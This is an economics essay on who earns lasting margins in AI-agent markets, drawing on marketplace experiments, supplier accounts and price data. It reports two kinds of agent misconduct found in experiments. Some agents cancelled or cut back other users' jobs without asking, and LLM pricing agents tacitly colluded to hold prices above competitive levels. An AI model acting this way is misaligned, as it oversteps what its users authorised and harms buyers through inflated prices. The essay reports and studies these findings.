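Buyers can be worse off when different companies own the gateways in a chain than when one company owns them all. The economist Joseph Spengler made this argument in 1950. Suppose one company owns the only marketplace for some service and another owns the only payment system that the marketplace can use. Neither company has any costs. If the final price is P dollars, buyers make Q = 100 − P purchases.

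The payment company first sets a fee, w, for each purchase. The marketplace then chooses its price, P, to maximize (P − w)(100 − P), which gives P = (100 + w)/2. Buyers therefore make (100 − w)/2 purchases, and the payment company earns w(100 − w)/2, which is largest when w is $50. The marketplace charges $75 and sells 25 units. The payment company earns $1,250 and the marketplace $625, for a total of $1,875.

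If one company owned both, it would maximise P(100 − P) by charging $50, selling 50 units and earning $2,500. Buyers would pay a third less per unit and buy twice as much, and the owners would earn more than before. The separate marketplace charged too much because it ignored the income that the payment company lost with every missing sale. With three monopolies in a row the price would be $87.50, so the problem gets worse as an agent ecosystem gains more gateways.

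ICLE counts the removal of such double margins among the benefits of vertical integration. The example justifies letting monopolists at two successive stages merge if neither will ever face a rival. But it doesn't justify having the monopolies, because if several companies competed at each stage, the price would fall to zero, the cost of supply in this example. It also doesn't justify a merger when one stage is already competitive, since that stage has no margin to remove. And a merged owner might refuse to process payments for other marketplaces, so a newcomer would have to build a payment system too.

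The two monopolists could also solve the problem by contract. The payment company could charge the marketplace a fixed $1,500 and nothing per purchase. The marketplace would then choose the $50 price on its own and keep $1,000, and both companies would be better off than with a fee per purchase. If agents make contracts cheaper to write and enforce, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, firms will have less need to merge to solve this problem.

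In the same example, competition can move a margin from one owner to another. Suppose new marketplaces enter until buyers pay only the $50 payment fee. Buyers gain a great deal, but the payment company now collects its fee on 50 purchases instead of 25. Its profit doubles from $1,250 to $2,500, the same profit a single owner of both stages would have made, and it keeps that profit until someone builds a second payment system.

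## Experiments with markets of AI agents

What an owner of AI agents can earn depends partly on how the agents trade, and researchers have begun to measure this behavior in small artificial markets. One ended with people handing over real belongings, while the rest involved only software. Simulations let researchers change one condition at a time, but the results depend on rules the researchers wrote. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested.

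### Whether a better agent gets better terms

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again.

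Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants then met to exchange the goods. The participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

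Because the same belongings were for sale in every copy, Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences were more than a fifth of the median price ($12) and about an eighth of the mean (about $20). In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented the seller, and $38 when Haiku did. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each. Since the agents chose whom to trade with, some of the price difference may come from finding more eager partners rather than bargaining harder.

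People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had obtained and 11 what Haiku had. That split could easily be chance, though with so few people, a modest real preference could also have gone undetected.

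This makes the stronger agent harder to sell. A user who moved from Haiku to Opus would gain roughly $2.50 per deal, so the stronger model's owner could charge at most about that much extra. But users who can't see the gain have little reason to pay for it or to leave the weaker agent. An owner might earn more by using the stronger agent in its own trades, where the extra money would show up in its accounts.

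Tougher instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for those participants' higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that instructions matter.

Anthropic sells both models and ran the test itself, with volunteers who were trading with colleagues. It did not try to make the market especially competitive. The gap between its best and cheapest models may have grown since the test. Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5, which *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used in its experiments, while Haiku 4.5 was still Anthropic's cheapest model in September 2026.

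A better agent can also take profit from a competing seller. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulated two firms selling an identical product, so the cheaper firm got every customer. One firm used a language model and the other used one of four conventional pricing algorithms. Over 2,000 rounds, the language model earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit by undercutting its rival while the rival was still trying out prices. Conventional algorithms of this kind needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle when they competed with each other.

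The advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. One such algorithm kept its price just below that of a language-model agent and took 71 percent of the profit. The owner of a good pricing agent may therefore keep its lead only until competitors buy better software.

### What the first offer is worth

A seller can also gain from an agent that answers quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where assistants look for a restaurant or a building contractor on behalf of customers. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating. Agents for the businesses answer questions and send offers, and the assistant pays for the offer it chooses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

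When the search tool gave them the three best matches, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers. But with every model, assistants strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. They accepted it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and in many cases almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest gap was 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors (60 percent against 13.3 percent). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests.

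Suppose three equally good restaurants compete for 1,000 orders and earn $2 on each. If the assistants had no bias, each restaurant would get a third of the orders and earn about $667. A restaurant whose agent always answered first would get 600 to 1,000 orders and earn $1,200 to $2,000. That speed would be worth about $533 to $1,333 to the restaurant, and a software firm that owned the only fast agents could charge almost that much. If all three restaurants rented equally fast agents, each would earn about $667 minus the rent.

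The marketplace delivers the messages, so it could instead delay some offers by a fraction of a second and charge sellers to have theirs arrive first. The assistant's maker could end both businesses by having the assistant wait for several offers before choosing, but it would have less reason to do so if fast sellers were paying the maker a commission.

Bansal and colleagues counted which offers the assistants accepted but did not measure how much cheaper a late offer would have to be to win, so the experiment does not show how much more a fast seller could charge. Their market was also static, so assistants could not learn from a bad purchase and businesses could not respond by becoming faster or cheaper.

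Another result weakens the hope that agents will force prices down by comparing every shop. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers were worse off by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but its customers did no better for it. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list brought in more poor offers early on, which the assistants accepted.

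These models date from 2024 and 2025, and no later experiment described here repeats the test on newer models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

### How work and wealth spread among agents

Unlike a human freelancer, an AI agent can be in several places at once. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) studied how this affects a labour market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. They built AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform where each agent spends a round either bidding for jobs or giving up that round's income to train in one skill. The platform ranks bids by price and by the agent's public rating for that type of job, with somewhat more weight on the rating. Good work raises the rating, which helps the agent win more jobs.

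Chiu and colleagues found that the more jobs an agent could hold, the more the work went to agents with the highest ratings. The effect was strongest when all jobs were of one type, where a single agent could dominate the market. If the platform lists 16 jobs and each agent can hold only one, the agent with the best rating leaves 15 for others. If that agent can hold 16, it may take them all, and its competitors then cannot improve their ratings through work.

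Chiu and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the agents shared the market. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one participant has everything. With one type of job, the coefficient was 0.70, equivalent to 30 out of 100 agents sharing all the work equally and the other 70 having none. With 64 types, it was 0.24, equivalent to 76 agents sharing the work equally and 24 having none. The platform keeps a separate rating for each type of job, so an agent with a poor record in translation can still become the leading agent for spreadsheets.

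The 100 agents in this test acted at random and did not run on language models. Chiu and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. The concentration therefore came from the platform's rules and the way ratings build on themselves, without any agent planning to take over. This also means a platform could reduce concentration by keeping its job categories and ratings separate.

Variety might not protect a real market this well, for two reasons. First, AI-Work treats each type of job as a separate skill, whereas a general model that improves at contracts may also improve at spreadsheets. In Chen, Elliott and Koh's theory, this kind of overlap lets one firm spread across industries. Second, the coefficient counts agents, not owners. If one company owned 50 of the 100 agents, the coefficient could be as low as 0.24 while that company did about half the work.

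Chiu and colleagues then replaced the random agents with eight language models and two simple bidding rules. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, won 15.0 percent of the market, just ahead of GPT-5 with 14.2 percent. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7 percent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,150, not far above the 1,000 that ten equal competitors would have. But each agent could hold only three of the 16 jobs listed in a round, which limits any agent to about 19 percent if every job is taken. This test could not have produced a dominant agent, so it provides little evidence about whether language models would concentrate the market.

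It reports that GPT-OSS-120B won work with low bids, which averaged 55 percent of the client's budget, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5's winning bids. Agents given short instructions to assess their own skills, watch their rivals and plan ahead won 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same model with standard prompts. Such instructions would not support a lasting margin, because a competitor could easily copy them. Newer models, including the GPT-5.6 models, have since succeeded GPT-5.

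*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) found that trade between agents can reduce inequality. Its market had 25 agents, which started with equal funds and ran on five inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent received tasks such as analysing data or editing documents, and had to hire another agent to do them. The hiring agent inspected the finished work and paid between half and all of the agreed price.

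When agents could hire each other, the Gini coefficient for wealth after 24 rounds was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when they did their own tasks. Each completed task also created 1.58 times as much value after computing costs. Over time more pairs of agents traded, and trade became less concentrated. Specialisation is a likely explanation, since an agent that is bad at coding loses less when it can hire one that is good at it.

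Each agent in this market had a private skill that the others could not copy. This rule excluded an obvious source of concentration, because the owner of a fleet would want to give the best skill to every agent it owned. Every six rounds, the market also removed the poorest agent and made a copy of the richest.

Liu and colleagues also told agents which model their trading partners ran on. Trade between agents with different models fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved overall. If agents in real markets also preferred partners running their own model, the owner of the most common model would have an advantage even without exclusive contracts, because its customers' agents would find the most partners.

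### One agent for everyone, or one each

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory favours a headquarters when central coordination makes everyone's effort much more valuable. Paliskara and colleagues ran experiments that come close to measuring this gain. They gave several people's requests either to one agent serving everyone or to a team with a separate agent for each person. The people had different goals but shared a scarce resource, and the agents in a team could message each other.

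In one setting, between four and 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight AI jobs that was too small for all of them. In another, four programmers facing a deadline shared the machines that test new code. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so other patients had to be moved to new times. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5. For the budget and the code, they are percentages of the best possible outcome. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment.

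| What people shared | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with better rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI jobs | 64 | 30 | Better than the single agent with 4 or 8 people |
| Machines for testing code | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Clinic appointments | 84 | 71 | 95 |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did. In the teams, another agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often not received the message when it paid.

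Larger teams had more trouble with the shared budget. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to 16 agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 models or Qwen cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, between about four and seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did.

The last column of the table shows that separate agents could do better than the single one once they had suitable rules, so these results from recent models are weaker evidence for central control than they first appear. For the shared budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that told the others what to put first. For the code, giving Opus 5 agents the order of priorities was enough. In the clinic, the agents needed instructions to book urgent patients the same day, to act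 on what other callers told them, and to finish the booking before ending the call.

These remedies coordinate the agents without giving them a common owner. A clinic can publish its booking rules whether its patients use one company's assistant or ten. Common ownership also doesn't guarantee coordination, since two assistants from the same company can interfere with each other. The experiments therefore support having someone set priorities, whether a public body, an industry association or a dominant company. Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared systems that arise on their own may have no such leader. A company that filled that role could then make itself hard to avoid.

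The single agent also had the advantage of receiving everybody's requests, which nobody had a reason to exaggerate. This would be harder to obtain in a market. A buyer and a seller who used the same agent would each have to reveal their limits to it, and neither could be sure whose interests it put first. None of the four settings required the agents to bargain over a price.

### Whether sellers' agents keep prices high

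Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple software can learn to do this. They had two sellers use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each choice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* recounts that the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a rival that undercut them, and then return to the high price. Other researchers have since disputed how much of this kind of result is real coordination. In some cases prices may stay high only because the programs stop experimenting too soon.

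In 2024, Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether such agents would reach high prices without anyone intending it. The agents did so quickly, although their instructions were only to maximize long-run profit. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans suggested concern about price wars. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews a related experiment in which language models selling several products divided the market between them, again without communicating.

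These early experiments gave every seller the same software. More recent ones vary the sellers, and their results vary much more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents instructed to pursue long-run profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 percent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less data about the other's past prices. When the second seller was a Q-learning program, the markup was 2 to 8 percent.

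Adding a third patient agent raised the markup to 36 percent, although the agents took longer to reach it. The markup fell to 11 percent with four agents and 3 percent with five. One new competitor may therefore not be enough to end a high-price arrangement if its agent behaves like the others. Markups also persisted when agents differed in ability. When a large and a small version of a model competed, the large one set a high price and the small one followed, and the markup was 21 percent.

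*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests whether it matters which company supplies the model. Four sellers with a cost of $1 competed in a market where the competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05 (Lerner indices of 0.25 and 0.51). When all four used Claude Haiku 4.5, they gained on average 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite they gained 72 percent, and with a DeepSeek model 24 percent. Four sellers using GPT-5 nano gained no extra profit, but customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost sales.

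Using different suppliers did not reliably restore competition. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers together gained 92 percent of the extra monopoly profit, more than when all four sellers used either model alone. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the average gain fell to 2 percent. The differences between particular pairs of models are uncertain because none remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The experiment also used each supplier's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

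Sellers whose agents pushed prices up earned less than the rivals who undercut them. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers $1.79. That six-cent difference let the DeepSeek sellers earn considerably more, and the Gemini sellers seldom responded by cutting their price. If a company rents out pricing agents that hold prices up while a rival supplier's customers undercut them, its own customers earn less and have a reason to change suppliers. The company would do better if it supplied every seller, as in Hadfield and Koh's example of collusion through a common supplier.

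The company that sets up the agents may influence prices as much as the company that makes the model. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices for sellers of an identical product, a setting in which Bertrand's argument predicts prices near cost. In the first, the agents saw every past price, including their rival's, and named a new price each round. Prices stayed high, and customers kept 15 percent of the total gain from trade. In the second, the agents saw a summary of their own results and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. Prices fell close to cost, and customers kept 95 percent of the gain.

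Further tests, in a market with differentiated products, suggest that price information mattered most. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, and so did replacing the full price history with a summary. In AI-Work, by contrast, showing agents the previous round's winning bids made them undercut each other and drove prices down. One possible reason is that many agents competed for each job in AI-Work, while Bichler and colleagues mostly tested two sellers competing over repeated rounds.

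Hiding prices is not a dependable remedy. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent that could not see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that a high price was safe. It followed the rival upwards, mostly charged slightly less, and earned 71 percent of the profit at the end. Bichler and colleagues ran each test that mixed the two kinds of agent only once, so the result shows only that this can happen.

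All these pricing experiments use a formula in place of customers, so no buyers' agents bargain, wait for a better offer or move a large group of households to another seller. In the experiments, the extra profit goes to the sellers. The owner of the agents would get part of it only by charging sellers to use them, and sellers would pay less if another supplier's agents kept prices equally high.

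### Entry, switching and fees

None of these experiments lets a new supplier of agents enter the market in response to an existing supplier's large profits. The sellers in the pricing experiments and the agents in AI-Work stay the same throughout. Diagon adds agents, but each new one is a copy of the richest agent, which resembles a successful fleet growing rather than a competitor entering.

The experiments also don't let users change suppliers. In its mixed markets, Anthropic randomly assigned people Opus or Haiku and charged for neither. Suppose it had instead let people choose, offered Opus free for three months, and then charged $2 per deal while Haiku stayed free. Some users would have paid, some would have switched to Haiku, and another company might have offered an equally good agent for 50 cents. Repeating this month after month, and letting the owner raise the fee as people grew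 used to their agent, would directly test whether a profit margin lasts.

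## Prices, fees and profits in today's agent markets

During 2026 the companies that supply AI models changed their prices every few weeks, and their customers were free to leave. Company accounts, price lists and customers' bills are therefore rough, early evidence of whether anyone earns a lasting margin from agents.

### What the model suppliers earn

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With that pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

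Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq in November, had higher revenue and an adjusted profit. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the revenue and margins from the company's filing. The adjusted profits in the table are the revenue multiplied by the margins.

| 2026, billions of dollars | Revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
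| OpenAI, April to June | 6.7 | −10.1 | −150% |
| OpenAI, July to September | 10.0 | −10.9 | −109% |
| Anthropic, April to June | 11.6 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Anthropic, July to September | 17.0 | 2.5 | 15% |

The two companies count revenue differently, as Dina notes. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 as revenue, while OpenAI may record only $80. If each earns $8 on the sale, Anthropic's margin is 8 percent and OpenAI's is 10 percent. This difference matters when margins are close, but it cannot explain the gap in the table.

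Anthropic's profit is recent. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's adjusted operating income at $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. The second-quarter figure was about $2.2 billion, which implies a loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter. Without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed this mainly to the cost of computing power, and also reported $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' gifts to charity.

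A supplier can make a large loss overall and still earn a margin on each task. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, writes that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 percent in 2025. Gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers, so it leaves out most of what OpenAI spends on developing new models. If one more task costs about as much to serve as the average one, a gross margin of 33 percent corresponds to a Lerner index of 0.33. The 33 percent figure predates the 2026 price cuts.

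Much of the money goes on to the owners of data centres. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or 48 cents of every dollar it took in. Anthropic says in its filing that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its long contracts. This fits the prediction that, while computing power is scarce, its sellers will collect part of the margin. Anthropic's spending doesn't reveal the data centres' own margin, which also depends on what they paid for chips, buildings and electricity.

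None of these accounts separates agents from other uses of models. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions. Token use includes both a program that summarises contracts and an agent that buys office chairs. The accounts therefore show what suppliers earn from the use of their models. If suppliers also took a share of the trade between machines, it would appear as commissions or advertising.

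### Two explanations for a loss

A supplier's accounts can show the same loss whether rivals are forcing its prices down or it is spending to gain a position that it hopes to exploit later. Suppose a company loses $1 billion this year on ten million customers, or $100 each. It might never recover the money because rivals keep prices down indefinitely, or customers might find it hard to leave after a year, allowing the company to overcharge each of them by $50 a year for five years.

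Several analysts favour the second explanation. The Chinese technology newsletter 降噪NoNoise (2026), in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了*, describes last summer's price cuts as a race to enter companies' workflows before switching suppliers becomes expensive, and expects only a few suppliers to survive. In June, the research firm Forrester argued in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that prices were still partly subsidised and that public shareholders would end the subsidy. Anthropic has since cut prices, but it has had public shareholders for only a few weeks, so this prediction has barely been tested.

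Anthropic's figures don't look much like those of a company selling at a loss to win customers. According to Tully, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by late October the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. According to Nolan (2026) in *What AI slowdown?*, both Anthropic and OpenAI attributed their September price cuts to models that cost less to run. OpenAI's losses are far larger, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI is accepting losses to gain market position.

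Margins broken down by how long each customer has stayed would help show whether lock-in raises profits. If a company that signed up two years ago pays more for the same work than one that signed up last week, lock-in is producing a margin. Price increases would also be informative, because customers who can easily leave will do so. Anthropic planned an increase in 2026, when it launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at a temporary low price, but in August it made that price permanent. It could have done this because it feared losing customers or because it was still trying to attract them.

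Investors clearly expect OpenAI to make profits, though they could be wrong. The company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). An annual profit of 5 percent of that value would be $62.5 billion, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI could earn that profit without charging monopoly prices if its revenue grew to $625 billion at a 10 percent margin.

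Long contracts for computing power could change how suppliers compete. According to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its third-quarter sales ran at an annual rate of $68 billion. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of its $630 billion of infrastructure contracts. If demand disappoints, it will have to pay for idle servers, and will gain by selling time on them at almost any price above the remaining cost of running them. If demand holds up, the same contracts could protect it, because the leaders will already have reserved computing power that a newcomer would need.

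### The price of a fixed level of capability

Comparing a supplier's price lists from two years can understate how much prices have fallen, because the newer model does more for the same money. A better measure is the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, the software developer Max Woolf (2026) reports that he used both and found them comparable. If he is right, the price of Astra's level of performance fell 80 percent in 26 days.

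The fall was even larger for agents. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so most of the text a coding agent uses has already been processed and stored on the supplier's computers, and suppliers charge less for it. The table shows the price of a hypothetical job with 100,000 tokens of new input, 50,000 tokens of output and 10 million tokens of stored text. The token prices come from Woolf, except those for Claude Fable 5.2, which come from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*.

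| Model | 2026 release | New input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Stored text, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $13.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $6.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $3.40 |
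| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $1.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller open-weight model | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.06 |

These costs hold only if every model needs the same number of tokens and succeeds at the first attempt. A cheap model that fails twice before it succeeds costs three times the amount in the table, and someone also has to spend time catching the failures. Large customers negotiate discounts, so list prices overstate what many of them pay.

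The cuts had only begun to show in the suppliers' accounts by the end of September. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Most of the effect of the Opus 5.5 price cut will fall in the fourth quarter, because Anthropic released the model only eight days before the third quarter ended.

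Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway through which software can reach hundreds of models. According to figures that Woolf reproduces, the average price customers paid per token on this gateway in the autumn was 43 percent of its April level. This average can fall because suppliers cut prices or because customers switch to cheaper models. A team that moves half its tokens from a $10 model to a $1 model lowers its average from $10 to $5.50, even if no supplier has changed a price.

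Price changes also varied widely between customers. Vercel reports that the gateway's price per token fell 13.6 percent in July, but the median team's cost fell only 2.9 percent. A quarter of teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 percent, while another quarter paid at least 20 percent more, often because they switched from very cheap models to more expensive ones. Total spending on the gateway kept rising.

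Spending elsewhere has grown more slowly. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that American business customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, spent only 1.65 percent more on AI in October than in September. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argues in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) that cheaper models threaten the growth of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Ramp's customers do not represent the whole economy, but the data reflect what they actually paid.

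### Open-weight models as substitutes

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on the company's gateway rose from 11 percent in April 2026 to 29 percent in June, when they accounted for less than 4 percent of customers' spending. These figures imply that in June a token from a closed model cost about ten times as much, on average, as one from an open model. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open models' share of tokens had reached a record 62 percent by 22 August. Shares of spending are a better guide than shares of tokens to who earns a margin, and closed models still accounted for almost all spending in June.

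How far open models trail the leaders depends on the measure. The investment firm Activant Capital, in *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), finds that the best open model in August scored about as well as a leading OpenAI model had six months earlier. Open models also vary widely in price. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median advanced open-weight model cost only about 15 percent less than GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, while the cheapest cost about 90 percent less. A closed supplier whose customers need the better open models therefore faces less price pressure than the most extreme comparisons suggest.

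A weaker substitute can still limit what a market leader charges. Suppose a closed model passes 85 percent of a firm's coding tasks at $1 per attempt, while an open-weight model passes 65 percent at 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, the open model saves $90 but fails 20 more times, so it is the better choice if each failure costs the firm less than $4.50.

If a programmer paid $80 an hour needs five minutes to repair each failure, a failure costs the firm $6.67 and the closed model is the better choice. The closed model's owner could charge up to $1.43 per attempt before the open model became the better choice. But many firms can test code automatically, and such a firm could try the open model on all 100 tasks for $10, then send the 35 failures to the closed model for $35. It would finish at least as many tasks as with the closed model alone, and would spend $45 instead of $100. The closed model's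 owner would still receive $1 per attempt on the hard tasks but would lose 65 percent of its sales.

Many of the cheapest substitutes come from China. Vercel reports that DeepSeek's models alone handled 22.6 percent of the tokens on its gateway in June, and 降噪NoNoise lists low Chinese prices as one cause of the American price war. OpenAI's largest price cut is consistent with that explanation. In July it lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80 percent. Woolf observes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. If a government barred firms from using Chinese models, closed suppliers would face less pressure to lower prices, unless open models from other countries replaced the Chinese ones.

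### How readily customers move

Businesses that use Vercel's gateway switch models freely. Vercel reports that those with large workloads use more than 30 different models on average and show no loyalty to particular makers of open models. In July, 81 percent of the gateway's tokens went to models that had not been on it six months earlier. Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0 to 10.7 percent, a faster drop than would be likely if its customers were locked in.

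These customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they probably switch more than other businesses do. They are also switching between models, and a shop that moves its purchasing agent from Gemini to DeepSeek keeps the same agent, gateway and instructions. So competition between models can be intense while the company that supplies the agent keeps its customers.

The financial research firm PitchBook makes a related case for lasting margins in its report *Anthropic* (2026). It expects a lead on benchmarks to fade within six to 12 months but switching costs to remain. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had 54 percent of the market for coding tools at large companies, and these companies had built it into the systems they use to test software, release it and check its compliance with regulations. Replacing the model would not undo that work. But OpenAI's Codex gained ground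 on Claude Code in the following months because it was cheaper, according to a report that Forlini cites. Switching costs are evidently low enough for some of these customers to move.

Consumers who pay for AI assistants also switch or cancel often. Mark Egan and three other researchers found this in American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. A cancellation is weaker evidence of competition than a switch, because someone who cancels may go back to a free version of the same assistant. Only 2.9 percent of consumers in the main data paid for any of these services in April 2026. The others cannot respond to a lower subscription price. If they use a free assistant, its owner has to earn money from them some other way.

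### What intermediaries charge

OpenAI has tried to earn money from free users through advertising and the Instant Checkout fee, for which its announcement gave no percentage. Advertising began in February and had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). That is only about 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue, but an assistant that charged merchants a 2 percent fee would need to handle $50 billion of purchases a year to earn as much.

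Besides collecting a fee, OpenAI learns which recommendation led to a sale when the customer checks out inside ChatGPT. A payments expert in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* calls this information "super valuable". OpenAI could use it to prove to advertisers that their ads work. Banks, by contrast, risk losing contact with customers, who have less reason to open their bank's app if they pay through an assistant.

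Card companies want agents to pay with the cards people already have. Mastercard planned to enable all its American cardholders for its agent payment service, Agent Pay, by 28 November 2025, according to American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*. Visa and PayPal have similar projects. A shop that takes a card payment from an agent pays a processing charge much as it does for any other online order. Card networks and banks already collect this margin, so its survival does not depend on a new owner of agents emerging.

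Ordinary card charges don't suit very small purchases. Suppose a payment firm charges 3 percent plus a fixed 30 cents. On a $90 pair of shoes, that comes to $3.00, or 3.3 percent. On a database query that costs 10 cents, it comes to just over 30 cents, three times the price of the query. x402 is meant to solve this problem by allowing stablecoin payments of less than a cent. Since x402 is a set of rules for messages, any margin goes to companies such as those that process the payments or issue the stablecoins. An issuer can earn interest on the money that backs its coins even if it charges users nothing.

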